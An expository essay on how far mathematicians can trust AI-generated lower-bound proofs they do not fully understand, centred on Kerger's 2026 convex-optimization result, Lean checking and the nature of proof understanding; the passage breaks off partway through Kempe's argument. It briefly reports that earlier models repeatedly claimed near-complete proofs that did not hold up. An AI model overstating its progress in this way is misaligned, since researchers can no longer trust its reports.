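# Trusting AI-found improvements to mathematical lower bounds that the author does not understand

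## Lower bounds, logarithmic factors and the kinds of proof

A lower bound is a proved statement that a quantity is at least a given size, for instance that every method for some task needs at least a certain number of steps. Researchers prove lower bounds partly to know when to stop looking for a better method. AI systems now find such proofs too. In *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, Kerger (2026) credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with solving a problem about a gap between bounds that dated back to 1996. Suppose an AI system gives a mathematician a proof that raises a known lower bound, perhaps only by a factor that grows like log n, and she cannot see why the proof works. What reason does she have to believe the result, and how does that change once a program such as Lean has checked the proof?

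### Bounds and their notation

An upper bound is a proved statement that a quantity is at most a given size. For example, showing that a method always finishes a task within 5n² steps proves an upper bound of 5n² on the number of steps the task requires. When the upper and lower bounds are equal, we know the quantity exactly.

They rarely meet exactly, and the precise count often depends on details of little interest, so computer scientists mostly compare rates of growth. Knuth (1976), in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*, proposed the definitions now standard in the field. For a function g(n):

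- g(n) is O(f(n)), "order at most f(n)", if there are positive constants C and n₀ such that |g(n)| ≤ C·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.
- g(n) is Ω(f(n)), "order at least f(n)", if there are positive constants C and n₀ such that g(n) ≥ C·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.
- g(n) is Θ(f(n)), "order exactly f(n)", if there are positive constants C, C′ and n₀ such that C·f(n) ≤ g(n) ≤ C′·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.

In each definition the constants are chosen before n, so a single C must work for every large n. Knuth wrote his letter because people kept using O for lower bounds. They would reject a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)", although O(n²) is only an upper bound and also holds for very fast methods.

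The notation drops constant factors and smaller terms. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a running time of 10n³ − 20n² + 1 becomes Θ(n³), which still lets a reader predict that doubling n will multiply the time by roughly 8. With a tilde, as in Õ, Ω̃ and Θ̃, the notation also drops any fixed power of log n. Kerger states his result as Θ̃(d²), where d is the number of dimensions. The lower bound is a constant times d²/log(d+1), and the upper bound is a constant times d²·log²(d+1). At d = 1,000, the logarithms alone separate the two bounds by a factor of about 330. Improving either bound by a factor of log d would be a new theorem, but the result would still be written as Θ̃(d²).

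Lower bounds come in two kinds that need very different checks. One kind can be proved by an example. Laying six coins flat around a central coin of the same size, all touching it, proves that the largest number that can fit this way is at least six. The arrangement is a certificate, which anyone who doubts the bound can inspect, regardless of where it came from. If an AI system found a better arrangement in a harder packing problem, someone could verify it by measuring the distances, without having to trust the system.

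A lower bound on the steps an algorithm needs has no such object to support it, because it covers every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. Kerger, for example, allows deterministic algorithms with unlimited computing power and exact arithmetic on real numbers. These algorithms may use any rule to choose each query from the earlier answers. Nobody can check every algorithm in such a class, so belief in the bound has to rest on the argument.

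### Sorting by comparisons

Sorting is the standard small example of a lower bound that holds for every algorithm, and the bound contains a logarithm. The task is to put n distinct items in order when the only permitted operation is comparing two of them to see which is larger. The bound is on the number of comparisons an algorithm must make in the worst case.

An easy argument shows that sorting n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons. If we draw a dot for each item and a line between any two items that the algorithm has compared, fewer than n − 1 lines leave the dots in at least two separate groups. Moving every item in one group above all the others would not change the result of any comparison made so far, so those results do not yet determine the order.

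Counting gives a better bound. There are n! = n·(n−1)·…·2·1 possible orders, and a correct algorithm must distinguish them all. Every comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. If 2ᵏ is smaller than n!, two different orders produce the same sequence, and the algorithm gets at least one of them wrong because it treats them identically. So k must be at least log₂(n!). With three items the easy bound is 2, but there are six orders and two comparisons can distinguish at most four, so the algorithm needs a third comparison.

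How large is log₂(n!)? The largest n/2 factors of n! are each at least n/2, which already gives (n/2)·log₂(n/2). Stirling's approximation for factorials gives the sharper figure n·log₂ n − 1.44n, roughly. From the other side, merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, supplies an upper bound:

| Items | Easy lower bound, n − 1 | Counting lower bound, log₂(n!) rounded up | Merge sort, worst case |
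|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 22 | 25 |
| 100 | 99 | 525 | 573 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 8,530 | 8,977 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 18,488,885 | 18,951,425 |

For 1,000 items, the counting argument raises the lower bound from 999 to 8,530 comparisons, and the true answer is at most 447 higher. The extra factor arises because each comparison yields at most one bit of information, and picking out one order among n! takes log₂(n!) bits.

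Someone who understands that sentence can work out what would happen if the rules changed, as well as repeat the proof. If a device could put three items in order in one step, each step would have six outcomes instead of two, and the counting bound for 1,000 items would fall to 3,300. She can also see why the bound does not apply to counting sort, which handles whole numbers from a small range by reading the numbers themselves and can finish in time proportional to n. And she has some idea where the argument might be slack, since it does not guarantee that an algorithm can split the remaining orders evenly at every step. For 12 items, counting gives a bound of 29 comparisons, but the true minimum is 30. This is roughly what it means to understand a logarithmic gain, and the mathematician with the AI's proof lacks that understanding.

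### Where logarithmic errors come from

Proofs gain or lose logarithmic factors in a few recurring places. One is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose each of N random errors exceeds t with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). Then the chance that any of them exceeds t is at most 2N·e^(−t²/2), which is below one only when t exceeds √(2 ln 2N). A bound that holds for all N errors is therefore larger than a bound for a single error by a factor of about √(log N). An author who bounds a typical error and later applies that bound to the worst of N has dropped this factor, and every formula will still look reasonable.

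*Matched Filtering from Limited Frequency Samples* (2011) studies how to locate a known pulse in a signal. The pulse may arrive at any moment in an interval, so the proof first controls the error on a coarse grid of possible arrival times. As a result, the bound explicitly includes the square root of the logarithm of the grid's size.

The proof must still handle moments between the grid points, and this can introduce a second logarithm. The usual tool is chaining, which starts with a coarse approximation, corrects it at successively finer scales, and adds up the contributions of the corrections to the bound. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) explains that the contribution at each level depends on how long the corrections are and on the logarithm of how many there are. The total then depends on how fast these contributions shrink. If log n levels contribute equally, the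 total carries a factor of log n, but if each contribution is about half the one before, the total stays below a constant. A small mistake about the rate of decay would therefore change whether the bound includes the extra logarithm. In the matched-filtering proof, the allowance at level j is proportional to √(j+3)·2^(−j−2), and these terms sum to just under one however many levels there are.

The third source is a supposed constant that depends on n. Merge sort sorts two halves of a list of n items and merges them with fewer than n further comparisons, so the total number of comparisons satisfies T(n) ≤ 2T(n/2) + n. A faulty induction seems to show that T(n) is O(n), because sorting each half takes O(n/2) comparisons, merging takes O(n), and the sum of these is O(n). This conclusion contradicts the counting bound. The mistake is in the hidden constant. If T(n/2) ≤ c·(n/2), then T(n) ≤ (c+1)·n,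 so the "constant" grows by one each time n doubles and reaches log₂ n after log₂ n doublings. Careful authors guard against this by listing what a hidden constant may depend on. In one of Kerger's corollaries, for example, the constants may depend on the exponent that sets the accuracy but not on the dimension.

Numerical tests mostly miss such slips because logarithms grow so slowly. In the table above, n rises a thousandfold between the last two rows, while the ratio of the counting bound to the easy bound rises only from 8.5 to 18.5. A wrong constant could account for much of a difference like that over any range a computer can reach.

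*Searching for Big-Oh in the Data*, by McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues, tested several simple rules for inferring a growth rate from measurements. The data included the exact average number of operations for quicksort, another comparison sort, at sizes from 10 to 1,000, with no random noise. The true rate is x log x. Five of the six procedures that they could apply returned a power of x between 1.18 and 1.24, and one of the five gave x^1.2 as a lower bound, which is false. These errors arise because log x, plotted on logarithmic axes, has slope 1/ln x, which is about 0.2 at x = 150 and changes so gradually that log x looks like x^0.2 over a modest range. McGeoch and colleagues found that none of their rules could reliably tell the two apart. A human analyst with a full statistics library and no information about where the data came from was wrong more often than any of the rules.

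There is also a problem in principle, because no finite set of measurements can refute a claim of the form O(n log n). Its defender can always say that the good behaviour starts at larger n. A definite claim, such as "at most 3n log₂ n comparisons", can replace it and could be refuted by a single bad input, but this test is useful only if the constant is tight. In an example from the same paper, the claimed cost is at most 100,000·n log₂ n, while the true cost is n log₂ n + 0.1·n(log₂ n)². The claim is false, but the smallest input that refutes it has a size of about 2^1,000,000.

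Physicists have had the same trouble in simulations of magnetic materials, where theory often predicts logarithmic corrections to a simple power law. *Logarithmic Corrections and Finite-Size Scaling in the Two-Dimensional 4-State Potts Model* reports that two predicted corrections, proportional to 1/log L and log log L/log L, were "virtually impossible to disentangle numerically" at the available lattice widths L. *Homotopy in statistical physics* describes a related case in which lattices up to 256 sites wide were too small to determine the exponent of a logarithm, and later researchers used lattices up to 2,048 sites wide.

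Experiments can help here. McGeoch and colleagues simulated a scheme that assigns jobs one at a time to the less busy of two randomly chosen processors. The existing analysis gave poor guarantees when jobs greatly outnumbered processors. In the simulation, the busiest processor's excess over the average seemed hardly to depend on the number of jobs, and other researchers then proved this. But that analysis was loose by far more than a logarithm, and the scheme was a specific one that a computer could run. A lower bound that covers every algorithm is harder to test. Refuting it requires an algorithm that beats it, and failing to find one may only mean that nobody has been clever enough. So a proof that claims Ω(n²) when the truth is n²/log n could survive a lot of numerical checking.

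### Informal and formal proof

The argument itself still has to be checked, and how to do that depends on its form. An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose for readers who can fill in the small steps themselves. The faulty induction about merge sort is an informal proof, and its error is in a step that many readers would fill in without stopping to check. A formal proof is written in a logical language, with enough detail that a program can check every step. In a formal proof, the author has to give the constant explicitly, and the program would reject c + 1 where the proof needs c.

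A proof assistant is software that people, and lately AI systems, use to write formal proofs and check them automatically. Lean is the most important one for this report. Kerger published two proofs of his lower bound, an informal one that he checked himself and a formal one in Lean.

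## A machine-found lower bound in convex optimization

Kerger published two proofs in July 2026. The informal proof establishes the theorem in his abstract, and the Lean proof establishes a somewhat weaker one.

### The problem

An engineer is tuning d settings of a machine. Each trial is expensive and gives her one number, the cost at the settings she tried. How many trials will she need to get close to the best settings?

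In Kerger's version, the settings form a point in the d-dimensional unit ball, which contains every point within distance 1 of the origin. The cost is an unknown function f that is known to be convex and 1-Lipschitz. Convex means that a straight line between two points on the graph of f never goes below the graph, so every local minimum is a global minimum. 1-Lipschitz means that moving a distance s changes the value of f by at most s. The algorithm picks a point to query, and what is called an oracle answers with the exact value of f there and nothing else. After its last query, the algorithm must output a point where f is within ε of its minimum.

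The task is much easier if the oracle also returns a gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the climb at the queried point, because roughly d queries are then enough. Without an oracle for gradients, an algorithm can estimate a gradient from d+1 values at neighbouring points if the function is smooth there, which suggests a total of about d² queries. In 1996 Vladimir Protasov gave a method that uses only values, also works for functions with kinks, and needs on the order of d²·log(d+1)·log(1/ε) queries. At accuracy 1/√d, this is the d²·log²(d+1) of the previous section.

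For thirty years the best lower bound was only of order d. It came from the easier problem, where algorithms can also use gradients, and it carries over because extra information cannot make a task harder. This left open whether a value-only method could be as fast as the gradient methods. Kerger's theorem rules this out by showing that, at accuracy of order d^(−1/2), any deterministic value-only algorithm needs at least a constant times d²/log(d+1) queries.

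With every constant set to 1 and d = 1,000, the old lower bound is 1,000 queries, the new one is about 145,000, and Protasov's upper bound is about 48 million. The constants in the actual proof give a much weaker bound. At d = 1,000, its explicit formula guarantees only that an algorithm needs more than 346 queries, and only if the permitted error is about three billionths. The formula first exceeds d at around d = 3,400. The theorem describes how the number of queries needed grows with d, so an engineer with a thousand settings learns little from it directly.

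Kerger also extended the bound to problems that add n yes-or-no variables to the d continuous ones. These problems require at least on the order of 2ⁿ·d²/log(d+1) queries, so in effect the algorithm has to solve the continuous problem again for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of yes and no.

The counting argument for sorting does not work for this problem, because it relies on each answer having only two possible values. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so in principle one answer could encode everything about the hidden function. A valid proof therefore cannot assume that each answer carries a limited number of bits, and Kerger's proof counts dimensions instead.

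### The proof in four steps

The proof begins with a family of difficult functions. An algorithm that must work for every convex 1-Lipschitz function must also work for these, so a bound for the family is a bound for the whole class. Take d = 2m and split each point into two halves, x and z, with m coordinates each. Every function in the family has the form

f(x, z) = the largest of x_i/2 + w_i·z, for i = 1, …, m,

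where w_1, …, w_m are hidden vectors of length at most 1/(200√m). There are m of them with m coordinates each, which makes m², or d²/4, unknown numbers.

The position of the minimum depends on nearly all of the m pieces. The minimizer points directly away from the weighted average of their slopes that is closest to the origin. Because the hidden vectors are so short, the weights in that average are almost equal, each within 0.02 per cent of 1/m. To find the minimizer, an algorithm must in effect find the average of all the hidden vectors, but each query reveals only the value of the largest piece.

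The second step is an oracle that delays choosing the function, like someone playing twenty questions who hasn't settled on an object and only makes sure that some object still fits all her replies. For each hidden vector, the oracle keeps an uncertainty set of the vectors that are still possible, which starts as a full ball. When a query arrives, the oracle computes, for each piece, the level that only a fraction 1/(4m) of the piece's set would exceed. It picks the piece with the highest level and returns a value y at or above that level, chosen so that a large slice of the piece's set gives exactly y. It then reduces that piece's set to the slice and every other set to the vectors that give at most y.

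For any choice of one vector from each remaining set, the largest piece at the queried point is exactly y, and the same holds at every earlier query. Each such choice therefore defines one fixed function that matches all the recorded answers exactly, which is how the proof handles their infinitely many digits.

The slice is flat, so the set of the selected piece loses one dimension. Each of the other sets keeps its dimension and loses at most 1/(4m) of its volume. With m = 2, for example, the sets start as two discs, and the first informative query turns one disc into a chord and leaves the other with at least seven-eighths of its area. Some queries reveal nothing new and remove no dimension. A query therefore removes at most one dimension from a total of m², which is where the d² comes from.

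The third step tracks volume, because a set could keep nearly all its dimensions and still be so small that the algorithm could determine the hidden vector almost exactly. The combined volume of the sets, measured relative to balls of the same dimension, falls by a factor of at most about 11·m^(3/2) at each query. If the algorithm makes at most m²/(100·log(em)) queries, where e is the base of natural logarithms, at least half of the sets keep 96 per cent of their dimensions and have at least the volume of a ball with about 85 per cent of the original radius.

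Urysohn's inequality, a classical result in convex geometry, states that among convex bodies of a given volume, the ball has the smallest average width. The width of a body in a given direction is the distance between the two planes perpendicular to that direction that just enclose it. A set with a large volume must therefore be wide in a typical direction. The proof needs one direction in which many sets are wide at once, because the minimizer depends on the average of the vectors. If the sets' total width is large when averaged over all directions, it is at least that large in some direction.

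The last step of the proof builds two functions. For the first, it picks from each of these large sets the vector farthest along the common direction, and for the second, the vector farthest in the opposite direction. Both functions fit every answer the oracle gave. The averages of their hidden vectors differ enough that their minimizers lie more than 1/600 apart. A deterministic algorithm receives the same answers for both functions, so it must output the same point, which is more than 1/1,200 from at least one minimizer. Each function rises at least quadratically with distance from its minimizer, so the algorithm's error on at least one of them is more than 10⁻⁷/√d.

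Someone who has followed the argument can tell which mistakes would be serious. Textbooks use different conventions for width, but a resulting error of a factor of 2 in Urysohn's inequality would change only the constants. An error in the volume count could matter more. The proof allows the logarithm of the volume to fall by a total of order m², and each query lowers it by at most log(11·m^(3/2)), which is of order log m. This gives a lower bound of order m²/log m queries. If a single query could shrink the volume by a factor of 2^m, the bound would be only of order m, no better than the old theorem's.

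The division also shows where the logarithm in the lower bound comes from. Part of it is essentially a union bound. The oracle must cut up to m sets at once while preserving at least three-quarters of their combined volume, so it can take only about 1/(4m) from each, and keeping only the selected slice therefore loses a large factor in volume. Removing the logarithm from this argument would require showing that a typical query reduces volume by only a constant factor, or measuring the sets in some other way. Kerger lists as an open question whether this loss, or the losses in Protasov's method, can be avoided.

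### How Kerger and the model produced it

Kerger, who teaches industrial engineering and operations research at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on the problem on and off for about a year and had tried earlier models. By his account, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 repeatedly produced reports of great progress with a single lemma left to prove, and he then made no progress on the lemma. He had even told GPT-5.5 Pro to use maxima of affine functions, the kind of family that eventually worked.

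He wrote a prompt of about ten pages for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, with a good deal of help from the model. He modelled it on one OpenAI had published alongside a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory. The prompt defines the task exactly and summarizes the known results. It instructs the model to assume that a complete solution is obtainable, to run up to 64 agents on different approaches, and to return only when a proof has passed several independent audits. A long section lists results that do not count, such as a proof that relies on unstated rounding of the oracle's answers, or an oracle whose answers are not all consistent with a single function.

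The prompt lists resisting oracles, maxima of affine functions, and arguments from width and volume as things to explore. The list has about ten groups of approaches and also includes ideas for a faster algorithm, so the prompt does not reveal the proof. It does show how much an expert had contributed before the model started.

Kerger first asked the model for a result at accuracy d^(−4). After 148 minutes it returned a proof, which turned out to work at the coarser accuracy d^(−3). He then gave it a similar prompt and the first proof, and after another 230 minutes it produced the argument at d^(−1/2). He estimates that he used the model for about two more hours to audit the proofs and about four for the work in Lean. These figures exclude his own time, which he has not estimated.

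He thinks the result uses no fundamentally new techniques, and that the hard part of such a proof is finding the right family of functions and the right strategy for the oracle. Two of his own earlier results have the same structure, so he is about as well qualified as anyone to check this one. He says he checked the argument himself before formalizing it in Lean, and his paper explains in words the purpose of each stage of the proof. He can say why the bound should be quadratic and where the logarithm enters, so he did not pass on a machine's output without understanding it.

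### What supports each claim

The Lean proof covers only the first result, at accuracy of order d^(−3), as Kerger says in Appendix A of the paper. He explains that formalizing the improved version would be a much larger job because Lean's available libraries lack much of the convex geometry behind Urysohn's inequality.

The difference in accuracy matters because a lower bound on the queries needed for rough accuracy also applies to fine accuracy, but not the reverse. This is because an algorithm that gets within a small error has also got within any larger one. At d = 1,000, again with constants of 1, d^(−3) is a billionth and d^(−1/2) is about 0.03. The Lean theorem is compatible with an algorithm that gets within 0.03 of the minimum in far fewer queries, and only the informal proof rules that out. The model built the second proof from the first, so the formal check may lend some support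 to whatever the two have in common. It does not cover the width argument, which the second proof needs and the libraries lack.

Kerger has put the Lean code in a public repository, so other people can rerun the check. A successful run does not show that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

The best outside evidence for the d^(−1/2) bound came from Peking University in the same month. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound of order d²/log d for every accuracy finer than d^(−1/2), and describes Kerger's work as independent and concurrent. Its theorem also covers algorithms that make random choices, which Kerger's does not, because his oracle builds its two functions against the queries of one particular deterministic algorithm. A deterministic algorithm is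 a randomized one that ignores its random choices, so if the Peking theorem is right, Kerger's bound is also right, up to constants, even if his proof has a gap.

The two proofs also differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence. Both use maxima of linear functions, but Zhang and colleagues draw k hidden vectors at random and fix them before the first query. They then track the best guess at the sum of those vectors, given the answers so far. The true sum has a squared length of about k. On average, each answer adds at most about (log k)/d to the squared length of the guess, so a good guess takes about d·k/log k queries, and k can be as large as order d. This proof does not track the volumes of uncertainty sets or use Urysohn's inequality, so an error in Kerger's volume count would have no obvious way to reappear in it.

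Both proofs lose exactly one logarithmic factor, for related reasons. The largest of k independent random values typically lies about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the average. This is the same factor that came from the union bound, and its square is of order log k. The logarithm may belong in the true bound, because a query that reveals the largest of many pieces is more useful than a query about one fixed piece. Or the two proofs, which use similar hard functions, may both be wasteful at the same step. An algorithm that needed only d²/log d queries would confirm the first explanation, but the best known algorithm needs d²·log² d.

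In September 2026 three members of the Peking group and further colleagues took up another question that Kerger had left open. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied smooth functions, which have no kinks, in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization*. Kerger's family can't be used for this case because a maximum of linear functions has kinks wherever two pieces meet, and rounding them off could let a single exact value reveal information about many hidden pieces. They found that the extra factor of d persists over a range of moderate accuracies. Beyond that range, their lower bound stops growing at order d^(4/3)/log^(1/3) d.

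Within two months of Kerger's preprint, Wu and colleagues cited his theorem as established prior work, though there was still no sign of a referee's report on it. The citation is some sign of acceptance, but it is weak evidence that anyone has checked the proof line by line, since their own argument does not use the theorem. Kerger's theorem was proved largely by an AI system, and their paper also came almost entirely from an automated research system, powered by GPT-5.6 Sol. They write that they reviewed and approved the claims afterwards, that they do not plan to submit the paper to a journal, and that a report on its Lean-backed audit will follow.

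The claims in and around Kerger's paper therefore have quite different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Near-quadratic lower bound at accuracy of order d^(−3) | Informal proof from the first session, Kerger's own check, Lean proof |
| Lower bound of order d²/log(d+1) at accuracy of order d^(−1/2) | Informal proof that Kerger explains and vouches for, and a separate theorem by Zhang and colleagues that implies it; no Lean proof |
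| Upper bound of order d²·log²(d+1) at the same accuracy | Protasov's published theorem of 1996 |
| Lower bound of order 2ⁿ·d²/log(d+1) with n yes-or-no variables | Informal proof that combines the d^(−1/2) bound with a published transfer theorem |
| The model produced the first proof in 148 minutes | Kerger's account, the printed prompt and a public link to the chat |

For the second row, the result that people will quote, the formal check matters less than the Peking theorem and experts' ability to follow the argument. The result also fits what specialists expected, which is a reason to believe it independent of either proof. Kerger remarks that a value-only algorithm with order d queries would have been extremely surprising, since it would have made optimization without gradients as fast as optimization with them. A proof that confirms what specialists already expect needs less support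 than one that overturns it, but specialists have no comparable expectation about the logarithm.

### A hypothetical case: the logarithm disappears

This last part is hypothetical. A mathematician who knows Kerger's proof as well as Kerger does asks a newer model to improve it. Some hours later the model returns a 90-page proof that any deterministic algorithm needs at least a constant times d² queries to reach accuracy of order d^(−1/2). This removes the logarithm from the lower bound. With constants of 1 and d = 1,000, the bound rises from about 145,000 queries to a million. That is still well below Protasov's upper bound of 48 million, so it contradicts no known result.

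She knows to look at the step in the old proof where the oracle could take only 1/(4m) from each set, which made every informative query use up something like log m. The new proof has no such step. It replaces volume with a quantity that takes two pages to define, then uses a recursion with eleven cases to show that this quantity falls, on average over all queries, by at most "an absolute constant". She checks about thirty of the inequalities and finds nothing wrong. But she cannot find the place where revealing the largest of m pieces stops using up so much, and when she asks the model, it gives her a fluent paragraph that restates the recursion.

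The claim could be true if some queries do contribute log m but an algorithm can make only a few of them before the contributions of the rest become small, like the quickly shrinking corrections in a chaining argument. However, one of the absolute constants may grow slightly at each level of the recursion, like the constant in the faulty proof about merge sort, and reach log m by the end, which would make the claim false. The written proof would look much the same in either case.

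She has little of the evidence that supported the earlier theorem. Nobody else has proved the same bound in another way. Experiments cannot determine whether a bound that covers every algorithm should include the logarithm, and everyone she asks in the field finds d² and d²/log d about equally plausible. If she also asked the model for a Lean proof, and a week later it delivered one several hundred thousand lines long that Lean accepted, she still could not explain to a colleague how the proof removes the logarithm.

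## What it is to understand a proof, and what understanding adds

The mathematician with the 90-page proof understands some of it. She checked about thirty inequalities and could defend any of them to a colleague, but she cannot say how they combine to remove a logarithm. People use "understand" both for being able to defend individual steps and for being able to explain how they combine, so we need to separate these meanings before asking what she is missing.

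Philosophers have mostly studied what it is to understand a proof by looking at what a person who understands one can do. Jeremy Avigad, in *Understanding Proofs* (2008), lists abilities such as filling in a step for a sceptic, giving an outline, telling the key steps from the routine ones, and showing where the proof needs each hypothesis. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics* (2024), look for a single idea behind such lists. They propose that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, so that the reader knows what each step is for. On Avigad's view, the mathematician has part of what understanding requires. Hamami and Morris might say that she has checked some of the proof but not yet understood it. We would ask her much the same questions on either view.

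The abilities that matter most for a machine-generated proof are following each line, holding the whole proof in mind, explaining why the result should be true, and reusing the idea elsewhere. Readers often have some of these abilities but not others.

### The four abilities and how to test them

Following a line of a proof means being able to justify it in more detail on request. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) describes Hamami's account, on which an informal proof is rigorous if one can routinely translate it into a formal one. The translation goes from ordinary prose through two intermediate levels to purely formal rules, and a reader who follows a line can do a small piece of it. In Kerger's proof, for example, she can explain that the oracle's cuts leave at least three-quarters of the combined volume because m losses of 1/(4m) each reduce the product by at most a quarter.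 A reader who can do this for any line picked at random follows the proof in this sense.

Whether a reader holds the whole proof in mind is harder to test, but an idea from Timothy Gowers provides one good way. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by nine mathematicians on a proof by an OpenAI model, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could rebuild it. A reader who holds the whole proof in mind should be able to write such a list from memory. For Kerger's bound, one short hint for each of the four steps might be enough.

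Gowers had a good part of this ability even though he could not follow every line. He writes that he lacks the algebraic number theory to assess the OpenAI proof in detail, but he could present its first steps as hints. He asked his coauthor Will Sawin for a later hint.

The third ability, saying why the result should be true, is the one the mathematician misses most. Asking for predictions tests it better than asking for an explanation, because a fluent speaker can restate the proof in other words, as the model did when she asked about the logarithm. *How to read Mathematics?* (2026), a study guide, tells readers to find where a proof uses its assumptions and to work through it with a concrete example. We can combine the two by dropping an assumption and asking what fails.

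Kerger's theorem, for instance, requires the permitted error to be at most a small constant times 1/√d. At d = 1,000, the lowest value of every function in his family is only about 0.022 below the function's value at the centre of the ball. If we allow an error of 0.05, an algorithm can output the centre without making any queries and be correct for the whole family. So the proof fails at that accuracy, and, as Kerger notes, a comparable bound there would need different functions. A reader who sees this knows something about the proof that she could not have learned by checking its inequalities one at a time.

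Similarly, if she understands a logarithm in the bound, she should be able to point to the step that produces it and say what would have to change to remove it. She can do both for the old proof but neither for the new one.

Reusing an idea often takes more than the theorem's statement. Kerger's extension to problems with yes-or-no variables relies on an existing theorem that carries lower bounds over to such problems, but that theorem requires all the hard functions to have the same minimum value, and his do not. Their minimum values are close together, so he divides the functions into 708 groups within which the minimum values differ by at most half the permitted error. If each group had a fast algorithm, one could run all 708, query the points they return and keep the best, which would solve the original problem faster than the lower bound allows. At least one group must therefore still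 be hard, and a small change to its functions gives them all the same minimum. The original theorem's statement does not include how close the minimum values are, so someone who had only the statement could not have made this argument.

### Two readers of AI proofs

On 2 August 2026 the computer scientist Henry Yuen wrote about a proof that OpenAI had just released in his field. The proof concerns games in which a referee questions two players who cannot communicate but may share entangled particles. The problem is to determine how quickly the players' best chance of winning n copies of a game at once falls as n grows, if their best chance of winning a single copy is below 1. Multiplying the separate chances can give the wrong answer, because the players answer all n copies together and can coordinate across them. Yuen had proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least as fast as some power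 of 1/n. OpenAI announced a proof that it falls exponentially for every finite game of this kind.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumes the proof is correct, partly because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization". He guesses he might need an afternoon to check the calculations. He also recognizes that the argument starts where his own paper stopped and uses tools from operator theory to get past the limits of his strategy. But he does not know why anyone would have thought of this approach, or what else the techniques might prove. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT questions and came away frustrated.

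So Yuen expected to be able to follow each line of the proof, but lacked the abilities he would need to explain the result or build on it. This was his first reaction, after a few days when he was too busy to look at the paper, and he may well understand it by now. His account is useful because he is about the best reader one could hope for. If he could not see at first why the approach makes sense, the difficulty is not simply a lack of background.

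He also complains that the write-up has pages of routine preparation and then presents the crucial transformation in Section 4 as if it were obvious. If people had written the paper this way, he would suspect them of hiding something. Readers use emphasis as evidence because authors who know what is new in their proof usually put it up front. A model may write this way whether or not its proof is sound, so misplaced emphasis is probably weaker evidence of a problem when a model wrote the paper.

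In 2015 Vincent Conitzer, who works on theoretical computer science and AI, posed an open question that nobody had since answered. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested trying to prove the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. After nearly an hour the model returned a proof of more than seven pages. Conitzer (2026), in *Even more on AI and math*, describes the proof as superficially well written, but he struggled to see the intuition or keep all its notation in his head. He and O'Donnell used the AI to search for faults, partly by checking many examples, and it found none.

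Conitzer decided it would be easier to prove the theorem himself. He wrote a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result, and he can hold this one in his head. He has therefore passed about as strict a test of understanding as there is, but only for his own proof, and he may still not understand the model's.

Conitzer's shorter proof shows that the theorem did not require the complexity he could not follow. It also gives him separate support for the result, since a mistake in the model's proof need not affect his. It is weaker evidence that machine proofs in general have short human replacements, because Conitzer had worked on related results for years and already knew the answer. He adds that people usually find their own proofs easier to remember than other people's.

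He distinguishes two purposes of a proof, making sure that a statement is correct and giving insight into why. Before computers, he argues, the best way to make sure a statement was correct was usually to gain insight into why. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) reviews interviews in which university students make a similar distinction and mention another purpose, supplying knowledge for later results.

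Unlike these two cases, another result in the batch that included Yuen's problem does involve a gain of roughly the logarithmic kind. It concerns computing the permanent, a function of the n² numbers in a square table. OpenAI's theorem is that circuits without division need at least on the order of n²·log log n gates. A circuit with two inputs per gate already needs n² − 1 gates to take in every number, so the whole gain over this easy bound is the factor log log n, which is about 2 at n = 1,000 with natural logarithms.

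An account by someone who tried to follow such a proof and failed would be useful here, but mathematicians do not seem to have published one. Authors may be reluctant to announce that they have published something they could not follow. Kerger's paper comes closest, but he could follow his proof. Scott Aaronson's *The QMA Singularity* describes a lower bound in quantum complexity whose proof has a key technical step from GPT, but he and a coauthor had written down the full proof themselves.

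### Does a lack of understanding hide errors?

Yuen thinks it likely that a proof he does not yet understand is correct, and so does Conitzer. Should the lack of understanding have made them more worried? The argument that it should goes roughly like this:

1. An informal proof can contain a false step that looks right on its own.
2. A reader who only checks the lines will miss some of these steps.
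3. A reader who also understands the proof has expectations about what each part should produce, and some false steps will clash with them.
4. Nothing else makes up for the check that the first reader lacks.
5. So an error is more likely to get past a reader who only checks the lines.

The faulty induction about merge sort supports the first two premises. Every line looks fine, even though one step is false because its "constant" grows a little each time. AI systems may worsen the problem that the second premise describes. In the commentary by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

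The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Someone who understands Kerger's proof expects a query to lower the logarithm of the volume by something of order log m. If a later page used a loss of order m, she would stop there even if the algebra looked right. A reader without that expectation would have to catch the mistake in the algebra. But a reader who expects a step to yield a certain result may not bother to check that it does.

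Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, is the standard cautionary example. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kempe used the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He removed that region, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put the region back. There is a colour left for it unless its neighbours use all four.

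Suppose the uncoloured region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and green regions that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, one can swap red and green along it, which frees red for the uncoloured region. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. One can then swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side, which frees blue.

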